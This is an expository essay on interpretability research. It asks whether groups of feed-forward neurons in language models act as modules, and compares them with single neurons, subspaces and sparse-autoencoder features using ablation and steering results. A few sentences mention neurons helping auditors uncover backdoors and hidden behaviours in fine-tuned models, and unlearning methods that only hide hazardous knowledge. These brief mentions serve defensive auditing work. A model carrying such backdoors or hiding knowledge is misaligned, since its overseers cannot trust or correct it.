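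The neurons divide into six clusters, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A cluster with period T represents the sum n as the angle 360° × n/T on a circle. For 18 + 4 = 22, the clusters with periods 5, 10 and 20 should produce angles of 144°, 72° and 36°, after subtracting full turns. The output vectors of a cluster's neurons, scaled by their activations, add up to represent the angle, so no single neuron has to represent it. The neurons in each cluster therefore work together in a much stronger sense than firing on the same text.

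The cluster with period 2 has two neurons, which distinguish odd sums from even ones. One fires when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other only when both are even. Removing the pair shifted probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. A search for co-activation would tend to separate the two neurons because they fire on different prompts, like the neurons for regular and irregular plurals in the made-up layer.

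### Ten million prompts without a chosen task

Shilov and colleagues searched the same model without choosing tasks. They used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. They added about 500,000 prompts that target behaviours already known to depend on few neurons.

For each prompt, they calculated attributions at the final token and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They left out the last two layers because influence there was spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt. This always selected 150 neurons per prompt, regardless of how much of the prediction they accounted for.

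They then built a graph by linking neurons that appeared on the same prompts much more often than chance, with the z-score described earlier as the strength of each link. Like co-activation, this graph would not directly link two neurons that have the same function on different inputs. Such neurons could still be grouped together if both are linked to the same neurons in later layers.

### Dividing the graph into communities

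To divide the graph, Shilov and colleagues looked for communities, groups with strong links inside them and weaker links between them. They scored each division by

H = Σ (E − γ n(n − 1)/2), summed over communities

where E is the total strength of the links inside a community and n is its number of neurons. A community has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, and each pair costs γ. Splitting a community in two therefore improves the score if the average link between the halves, counting missing links as zero, is weaker than γ.

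For example, suppose neurons A and B have a link of strength 300, C and D also have a link of strength 300, and the four links between the pairs have strength 100 each. At γ = 64, keeping all four neurons together scores 1,000 − 6 × 64 = 616, while separating the pairs scores 600 − 2 × 64 = 472, so keeping them together is better. At γ = 256, separating the pairs is better, with a score of 88 compared with −536 for keeping them together.

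A constant penalty per pair is useful for finding small groups in a large network. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov, 2011) shows that maximising the usual modularity score, Q, can miss them. In a ring of fully connected groups of six, with one link between neighbouring groups, merging neighbours gives a higher Q once there are more than 32 groups. With a constant penalty, whether merging improves the score doesn't depend on the size of the ring, which matters for a graph that could include up to 430,080 neurons.

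Checking every division is impossible, so Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) introduced it in *From Louvain to Leiden* to fix a flaw in the popular Louvain algorithm. Both algorithms start with every node in its own community, move nodes one at a time to improve the score, then treat each community as a single node and repeat. Louvain can move a node out of a community even when that node is the only link between two parts of it, which leaves two unconnected parts in the same community. In tests, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected. Leiden adds a step that can split communities before they become single nodes, which guarantees that the final ones are connected.

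The value of γ determines how closely related the neurons in a community must be. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1,000 of ten million prompts. By the rough z-score formula from earlier, they would need to share about 10 prompts to reach a z-score of 32, about 81 to reach 256, and about 324 to reach 1,024. No single value suited every function, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm with γ set to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons. A neuron can belong to only one community at each value of γ, but communities found at different values can overlap.

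### Three removal tests

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on about nine million new prompts. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities p and the probabilities q after an ablation:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over tokens

If the model was certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.2 nats means the token's probability falls to 82%, and 0.7 nats means it falls to about 50%.

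Let S be a set of layers that contain members of community C. A community passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions in the same S:

- Necessity: KL(p‖p without C in S) ≥ 0.7
- Sufficiency: KL(p‖p with only C and the always-on neurons kept in S) ≤ 0.2
- Layer necessity: KL(p‖p with only the always-on neurons kept in S) ≥ 0.7

Removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero at the final token only. The third condition is needed because, without it, any community would seem sufficient in a layer that hardly affects the prediction. It would also reject one of the two cancelling French neurons taken alone, because removing that neuron changes the output but removing the whole layer does not.

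A community can pass on the basis of only some of its layers. The researchers tried every run of consecutive entries in its list of layers, so a community spread over ten layers has 55 chances to pass on each prompt. With thousands of communities, some will pass by luck, so the results must be compared with those for shuffled communities.

### Six neurons for words after "an"

The clearest example is the group that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". It passed the test on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7% ended in the article "an". Shilov and colleagues then studied its six neurons in layers 2 to 14, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" that they chose without checking whether the group passed.

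| Change in the six layers | Median KL (nats) | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing the six neurons drastically changed the top token's probability, which had averaged 0.57. After "Diagnostic services play an", for instance, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Removing only the original six also did more damage than removing all but four of the 86,016 neurons in their layers, probably because some of the others raise the probability of words that don't fit after "an".

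The four always-on neurons seem to be a feature of this model rather than a product of one method. Three of them are also among 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues left out of their circuits because those 12 appeared in every dataset at many token positions.

These results show that the six neurons are necessary and sufficient in their layers for most "an" prompts. They are weaker evidence that the neurons do nothing else. Shilov and colleagues tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its members had a high attribution. They also counted a prompt as a failure if the community was necessary but not sufficient, even though removing the community harms the prediction there. The 99.7% figure could therefore be high even if the neurons also contributed to other predictions. Calling the community a module in the strict sense would require measuring how much its removal harms predictions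 on text without "an".

### Redundant groups and critical neurons

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed, to see how the neurons contribute. For each subset, they removed everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons. The table shows some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer.

| Members kept | Average KL (nats) |
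|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest on its own, but removing it from the full set makes almost no difference. The six neurons are not exact copies, since the layer-14 neuron alone does far more than three of the others together. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other. With −KL as the score in Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 have an interaction of about −0.57, which also counts as redundant.

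Other groups depend much more on individual neurons. A community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy names from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the community changed the top prediction from "Delta" to "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Passing the tests as a group therefore doesn't show how much each member contributes, and in some communities one neuron may account for most of the effect.

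### How many predictions the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues counted a prompt as explained if at least one community passed all three tests on it. The table shows how the share of explained prompts changes as the requirements get stricter.

| Maximum size of community | Minimum layers in which it passes together | Prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | 4 | 8.7% |
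| 128 neurons | 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | 8 | 2.5% |

The six values of γ together covered 10.3% of prompts, compared with 5.7% for the best single value, 256. Adding eight more values raised coverage by only 0.1 percentage points, so a finer choice of γ would probably not cover many more prompts.

For comparison, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes the same. In a separate run on one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9%, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together. Some shuffled communities may have succeeded because they contained a neuron that is sufficient on its own.

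A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then classified 5,281 communities found at γ = 256. The middle column gives each type's share of the prompts these communities explained, and the last column gives its share of the communities.

| Type of behaviour | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
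| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of the communities have narrow functions. One community of six neurons promotes "each" when the phrase "each other" comes next. Another community of two neurons suppresses the word "fraction". Removing those two neurons raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. Few communities deal with grammar, but they account for many prompts because grammatical rules apply so often.

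Some communities affect more complicated predictions. After "799 = 17 x", removing a group of 42 neurons changed the top prediction from 47, which is correct, to 43. But only 2.9% of the explained prompts were classified as retrieval or computation, which is less than 0.2% of all the prompts tested. The labels are approximate, since no one checked most of them by hand.

### Why activity alone finds so little

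The most important comparison for co-activating groups varied only the score used to choose the top five neurons in each layer. All runs were at the same million-prompt scale.

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Activation, adjusted for each neuron's usual range, × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
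| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Activation only, adjusted for each neuron's usual range | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

All three scores that don't use gradients did slightly worse than shuffling. Adjusting for each neuron's usual range didn't help, so popular neurons can't be the whole explanation.

The fourth row is especially informative. If θ is the angle between a neuron's output vector v and the gradient g, then

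|a (v · g)| = |a| ‖v‖ ‖g‖ |cos θ|

The length of g is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The first and fourth scores therefore differ only in |cos θ|, which measures how well the neuron's output lines up with a direction that affects the prediction. Including |cos θ| raised coverage from 2.74% to 9.94%.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a |cos θ| of only about 0.01 to 0.02. A neuron with |a|‖v‖ = 10 and |cos θ| = 0.01 contributes ten times as much to the layer's output as one with |a|‖v‖ = 1 and |cos θ| = 0.3, but has only a third of the effect on the prediction. A search based on activity will select the first neuron, and a prompt may activate many like it.

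This is direct evidence against treating co-activation as a sign that neurons work together on a prediction. However, the shuffled communities were a demanding baseline because they were made from real communities that had already explained at least one prompt, so they contained neurons identified as influential by attribution. Shuffling the activation-based communities themselves would show whether their grouping adds anything. The experiment also kept only the five most active neurons per layer, while methods such as ULCMOD use every neuron's activations. Those methods might still find groups that track a topic or language, which this test was not designed to measure.

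### What "sufficient" leaves out

The sufficiency test leaves the attention layers and the feed-forward layers outside S running and changes nothing at earlier tokens, so a community that passes doesn't produce the prediction by itself. When the six "an" neurons preserve a prediction, 26 other feed-forward layers are still running in full at the final token. The 10.3% figure means that a small group can stand in for at least one layer's neurons on about a tenth of prompts, not that small groups explain a tenth of the model's predictions from beginning to end.

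Predictions often depend heavily on neurons at earlier tokens. In the agreement circuit, many of the important neurons act at the subject rather than at the last word. In the *ADAG* experiments, Arora and colleagues found that the first-layer neuron contributing most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time. Shilov and colleagues' search cannot find groups that work across several tokens, such as neurons that read the numbers in "2+5=" and others that then add them.

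Their coverage may also understate how much of the model's behaviour depends on small groups. The ten million prompts may contain too few examples of a behaviour, and attribution may miss neurons because of saturation or cancellation. The Leiden algorithm may separate neurons that work together, particularly if a neuron belongs to several groups. Prompts on which no tested set of layers is necessary cannot count as explained, even if the model handles them with small groups that have backups elsewhere.

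A search like this can miss many of the neurons in a mechanism. Shilov and colleagues ranked layer 18's neurons by their average attribution on addition prompts, and the top 40 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. Forty neurons chosen at random would include about 0.08 of the 28 on average, so attribution clearly detects the mechanism. But the top 40 still left out 11 of the neurons, and the main search allows only five per layer on each prompt. The addition community found by the main search has eight neurons across layers 18 and 19.

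## Are groups a better unit than single neurons or directions?

A group can pass the removal test and still be a poor unit of explanation if single neurons, or directions that cut across many neurons, explain the same behaviour better. Every candidate unit can be judged by whether its description predicts what it does on new text, whether changing it has the effect the description implies, and how much of the model such units cover.

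### The superposition argument

The main theoretical objection to neurons, singly or in groups, is that networks may store features in superposition. The argument has four premises:

1. A network represents each feature, such as "this text is French", as a direction in the space of activations.
2. There are more useful features than neurons.
3. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.
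4. Most features are absent from most tokens, so features with overlapping directions rarely interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of interference.

If all four hold, a network loses less by giving extra features overlapping directions than by leaving them out. Each feature then involves many neurons, each of which also takes part in many other features.

Elhage and colleagues showed that this happens in a toy model. The model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to recover them with ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored more than two when features were rare.

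The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let h = x₁ − x₂, with ReLU(h) as the estimate of x₁ and ReLU(−h) as the estimate of x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, both estimates are correct, but if x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and both are wrong. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, both are present on only 1 token in 10,000, whereas leaving x₂ out would cause an error on 1 in 100.

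Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. Some early evidence from language models came from sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from only a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features seemed to depend on combinations of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context.

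### What superposition predicts for groups of whole neurons

Superposition does not rule out modules made of whole neurons. What matters is how many neurons each feature uses.

If each feature is spread evenly over k random neurons in a layer of n, removing the k neurons that carry the French feature also removes, on average, a share k/n of every other feature's squared length. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with k = 40, that share is about 1%, and a damage matrix would look almost perfectly diagonal. With k = 2,000, the share is about half, and no group of whole neurons would be specific to one feature. The school subjects that Armstrong and colleagues could read with a probe but could not isolate by ablation may be closer to the second case.

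Removing only the French direction, while leaving the rest of those neurons' activity in place, would damage other features much less. If the signs of the weights are random, every other feature loses about 1/n, or 0.02%, regardless of k. So under superposition, removing a group does k times as much collateral damage as removing a direction. That damage would be spread thinly across thousands of unrelated functions, so a matrix with four or five columns can easily miss it.

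Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, though people often treat them as such. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways they can arise: perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, features that the network represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations with no separate features at all. As an example of the perpendicular case, suppose two neurons have the activations (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. Both respond to both features, although there are as many neurons as features. Removing either neuron damages both A and B, so no group of whole neurons isolates either feature. A simple rotation does, since adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly A.

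Some researchers doubt that feed-forward neurons are in superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward hidden layer, for models trained close to their full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 112 feed-forward neurons for every dimension of the stream. Linsefors also notes that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, found fewer working components in feed-forward layers than there are neurons. This is some evidence against superposition in those layers, although VPD may have missed components.

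If Linsefors is right, the main theoretical objection to using groups of whole neurons no longer holds, but the same is true for single neurons. Groups would then be worth using only if they explained something that a list of their members doesn't.

### The case for single neurons

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons can be understood one at a time. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

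These figures differ greatly from earlier ones. Cammarata recalls that an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Cammarata also argues that the different things that share a neuron are usually related, because neurons grow during training in the way a branch puts out smaller branches. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Under superposition, the combinations should instead be arbitrary, since any features that rarely occur together can share a neuron. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

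Cammarata also withdraws an example that had helped to persuade the field. In an image model, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination. Many other messy neurons in the same model's late layers resulted from its architecture. With ordinary design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

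The number of concepts a neuron responds to depends partly on how weak an activation one counts and how broad a concept may be, as Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines, which could count as one concept or three. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons showed no arbitrary mixture of concepts when only strong activations were counted.

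Tigges and colleagues tested these ideas more systematically on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output, then sorted these small circuits into "modes", each a distinct computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote plain-language descriptions of the neurons.

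The descriptions were tested in three ways. First, given only a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Second, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Restoring an ablated neuron with these predicted activations undid 73% of the loss increase that could be undone. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 nats and the best possible restoration undoes 0.008 of that, the predicted activations would undo about 0.006. Third, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

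Using random text for comparison makes the detection test fairly easy. A description as vague as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random ones. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about other ships. Even 95% accuracy can also leave many false alarms. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, only about 16% of the passages the judge flags will activate the neuron.

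Simulation is much better evidence because it tests whether the description is precise enough to replace the neuron. It is also relevant to the second question because the simulated activations are put back into the model. Simulation covers only strong activations, but the weak ones seem to matter little, judging by the same researchers' sparsity experiment.

### Two inputs, one output

Evidence that neurons are polysemantic usually concerns what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons add to the residual stream.

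One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It contributes the word "John" to two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John at all. Judged by its inputs the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture of computer security and the Bible, but its output has a simple meaning. (It does this with negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.)

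Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. That would make it easier to compare neurons in different layers, including neurons in a group that spans several layers.

The 1% figure counts against the idea that a neuron's contribution is usually an unreadable mixture. It does not refute superposition in general, because a neuron can have one output and still respond to many features, and superposition in the residual stream would affect how later layers read that output.

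Their results on facts are the most relevant to groups. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a single neuron was rarely necessary. Yet the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled the fact through several interpretable paths. Disrupting a fact therefore means removing a group of neurons, even though its members can be described individually. This fits the finding that any one of the six neurons for words after "an" could be removed without much harm.

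In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap asked whether single neurons are useful in practice. They used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on each neuron's description, its outputs and the passages that activated it most. This required no training or labelled examples.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model by adding neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger. In another test, most methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it, and neurons helped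 show how.

These are good results for a method that needs no training, but the method is weakest at detection. Groups might help there, because a classifier can combine evidence from many neurons. However, the classifier's success would not show that those neurons form a module, because it weights them to fit a label.

### How far the dataset decides the answer

A neuron can seem to have a simple description because the test text never includes the inputs that would complicate it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised this objection to Goodfire's work. testingthewaters argues that the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation should help us do this better than reading the prompt would. The proposed tests use gibberish, patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, system prompts,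 jailbreaks, and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely.

Suppose a neuron responds to ships and also to a string of symbols found only in jailbreaks. On ordinary text, the description "ships" will predict its activations, and text written from that description may activate it more strongly than anything in the corpus. Neither test would reveal the second trigger. Writing new inputs can show that a description captures something that activates the neuron, but not that it captures everything that does.

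The objection concerns what the evidence covers, and testingthewaters reports no experiment in which the descriptions fail. Cammarata's approach of watching neurons grow during training might reveal some unusual triggers, but only if the sample includes the training text that produced them.

The objection applies even more strongly to groups. The architecture fixes the boundaries of a neuron, so the dataset affects only how the neuron is described. With a group, the dataset also affects which neurons are included. For example, Shilov and colleagues' graph, built mostly from web text, would not link two neurons that share a function only in jailbreaks.

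A separate problem affects mixture-of-experts models, where a neuron runs only on the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on those tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not check Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity. The problem does not affect Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, which has no router. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

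### Subspaces that cut across neurons

If functions are separate but don't line up with neurons, one can look for subspaces instead. A subspace is a set of directions and their combinations. Saha and colleagues looked for a matrix Q that divides a layer's activations h into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first block should contain what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the third everything else. To remove function A, one sets z_A to zero and converts back with Q⁻¹.

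Q could be a permutation, a rotation or a general linear map. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a group of whole neurons. A rotation can mix neurons but keeps all angles and lengths, so the blocks are perpendicular. A general linear map, with a limit on how much it can stretch the space, also allows blocks that are not perpendicular. For example, it can place features along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) on different axes, which no rotation can do.

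The table shows the index of double dissociation for the two recurrent networks described earlier.

| How the functions are separated | Network with tanh | Network with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, assigned by selectivity | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, best assignment found by search | 0.08 | – |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the tanh network, even a search for the best groups of neurons found almost no separation, but a rotation revealed a clear one. Someone who tested only whole neurons would have concluded that this network had no modules. In the softplus network, groups of whole neurons already captured most of the separation.

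This shows that whether groups of neurons are a good unit can depend on the activation function. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, while tanh flattens out at both ends. The feed-forward layers of most language models use functions closer to softplus, which is mildly encouraging for groups, but results from these recurrent networks are weak evidence about language models.

More freedom in choosing the map also makes it easier to find a separation by chance. Saha and colleagues used ablation to test the separation on data they had not used to find Q, and they report control experiments suggesting that the learned maps reveal existing structure instead of creating it. The search did not always find the map with the highest index. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must have an index at least as high as the best rotation's, but the softplus network scored 0.73 with a rotation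 and 0.70 with a linear map. Training optimised each block's performance on its own task, not the index.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Saha and colleagues did not remove anything from them. They averaged the penultimate layer's representation over all the tokens of a sentence, learned one subspace for syntax and one for meaning, and checked which sentences were neighbours in each. For syntax, they measured

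selectivity = (a − b) / a

where a is how often the syntax subspace retrieved a sentence with the same grammatical template, and b is how often the meaning subspace did. A score of zero means that the syntax subspace has no advantage. Selectivity for the top match was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. For meaning, the scores were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66. (The paper's text attributes these figures to GPT-2 XL, but the caption says Pythia 410M.)

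These results show that information about syntax and meaning can be separated, but not that the model uses the two subspaces separately. They also don't concern feed-forward neurons. The permutation reordered the coordinates of the layer's final representation, and if the axes of a transformer's residual stream are largely arbitrary, there is no reason to expect syntax to line up with them. Paraphrases often share many words, which may explain part of the result for meaning. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests as the next step.

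Subspaces and groups can be used together. Feucht and colleagues, for example, used a subspace to find their 28 addition neurons. The subspace describes what the neurons represent together, and the neurons show which parts of layer 18 write to it.

### Groups of learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions, so it is not limited to neurons or to functions that researchers name in advance. But SAE features also activate together, which again raises the question of whether groups are a better unit than single features.

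Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built groups from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. For each prompt, they took the five strongest features at every token and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. They discarded features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. Each connected set of the remaining features was a candidate module.

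They tested questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as "China" with "capital city". Removing the China features changed the top answer from "Beijing" (97% probability) to "Madrid" (39%), followed by other capitals. The model still predicted capital cities but no longer linked them to China. Removing the capital-city features instead spread the predictions across words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing".

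Deng and colleagues then removed the features for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified the features for another one. For example, if they replaced the features for China with those for Nigeria, the model should answer "English" when asked about China's language. The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
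| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, strongest single features only | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The questions were worded differently from the prompts that supplied the features, so the groups for country facts generalise a little. They were also specific, since removing them left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. The verb groups were much less specific, and removing them cut accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks. When the researchers tried to steer the model from other verbs to the past tense of "sink", it sometimes wrote "sought" or "slid", so the features may have represented words starting with "s".

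Deng and colleagues take the gap between groups and single features as evidence that concepts are distributed over many features. But groups also have a simpler advantage in this comparison, because researchers can intervene on them in many layers instead of one. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so correlated features in neighbouring layers may all represent the same piece of information. Intervening on one direction in all the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

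The links also form easily. If two features fire on the same single token of a prompt and nowhere else in it, their correlation is exactly 1. Any two features that respond to "China" in neighbouring layers will therefore be linked, whether or not one affects the other. The groups get their meaning from the ablations, and the researchers chose groups partly by their effects when ablated. For translation and verbs, they combined several groups by hand.

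Descriptions of the individual features predicted little. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. Intervening on the whole group had the effect the researchers expected, even where the labels of its members would have been misleading. Tigges and colleagues report much better descriptions for single neurons, although they used a different model and more elaborate methods.

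Transcoders are more relevant to feed-forward groups than these SAEs because they are sparse networks trained to reproduce what a feed-forward layer computes, while the SAEs only reconstruct the residual stream. When Deng and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with transcoder features, steering succeeded only about 27% of the time. They present this as a proof of concept.

### When a finer dictionary dissolves the group

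Groups of SAE features may partly reflect how many features the researcher chose to have the SAE learn. In a 2024 project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied features that fire on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

The score only partly corrects for popular features. For the pairs of neurons in the earlier table, it gives A and B a score of 420 / 3,580 ≈ 0.12, and C and D a score of 30 / 170 ≈ 0.18. This correctly ranks C and D higher, but the gap is too small, because A and B would have scored 0.11 by chance and C and D only 0.005. Clarke and colleagues also compared actual co-occurrence with what would be expected if features were independent, and found that some pairs occurred together much more often than expected.

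Some clusters made sense only as a whole. In Gemma, one cluster fires on "of" in phrases about amounts. Its central feature is active every time, and other features distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. Labeling each feature separately would miss this scale. The central feature resembles the core shared by Shafran and colleagues' groups for days of the week.

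But clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAEs grew from 768 features to 49,152. Clarke and colleagues infer that co-occurrence is mainly a property of small SAEs with coarse features. A wider SAE can have a separate feature for "many of", so representing it no longer takes a combination of features. Whether the model appears to represent amounts with a cluster or with separate features therefore depends on the SAE's size. Neurons don't have this problem because the model has a fixed number of them, but groups of neurons have a similar one whenever researchers choose the number or tightness of the groups.

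### Comparing the units

The table sets the best evidence for each unit against the three questions.

| Unit | Predicts behaviour on new text | Intervening has the expected effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 95% detection against random text | Simulated activations recover 73% of recoverable damage | Every feed-forward neuron, but many per prediction |
| Groups of neurons | Nearly all prompts where the "an" group passed ended in "an" | Removing its six neurons disrupts most such predictions | At least one layer on 10.3% of prompts |
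| Subspaces | Retrieve sentences with matching syntax or meaning | Double dissociation, in recurrent networks only | Two chosen functions at a time |
| Groups of SAE features | Steering survives a change of wording | 19% to 98% success, depending on the task | Three sets of short questions |

Coverage means something different in each row. A list of single neurons leaves nothing out, but in a large model the list for one token is far too long to read. Grouping neurons shortens the list, but only for a minority of predictions. Subspaces like those Saha and colleagues learned cannot cover a whole model without a list of the model's functions.

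SAEs are meant to capture everything in the activations they read, but they lose some of it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer made a model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats undoes a great deal of training. SAEs have had two years to improve, so the exact penalty is probably out of date. But an explanation in terms of SAE features can still miss part of what the model computes, even if it accounts for everything the SAE captures.

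The units also differ in how easily they fit chance patterns. Choosing six neurons from the 86,016 in six of Llama's layers takes about 89 bits of information. Specifying a single direction in just one of those layers takes 14,336 numbers. A direction that passes a test has therefore had many more opportunities to succeed by accident, and needs a stricter null model. This isn't a hypothetical worry. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish.)

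Few studies compare these units directly. Shafran and colleagues' groups of neurons steered better than SAE features, and Shone and Dunlap's single neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but the two studies used different tasks. No study here compares all four units on the same predictions in one dense model. Such a comparison would have to give every method the same text, limit how much each intervention can change, and test the units on functions that weren't used to find them.

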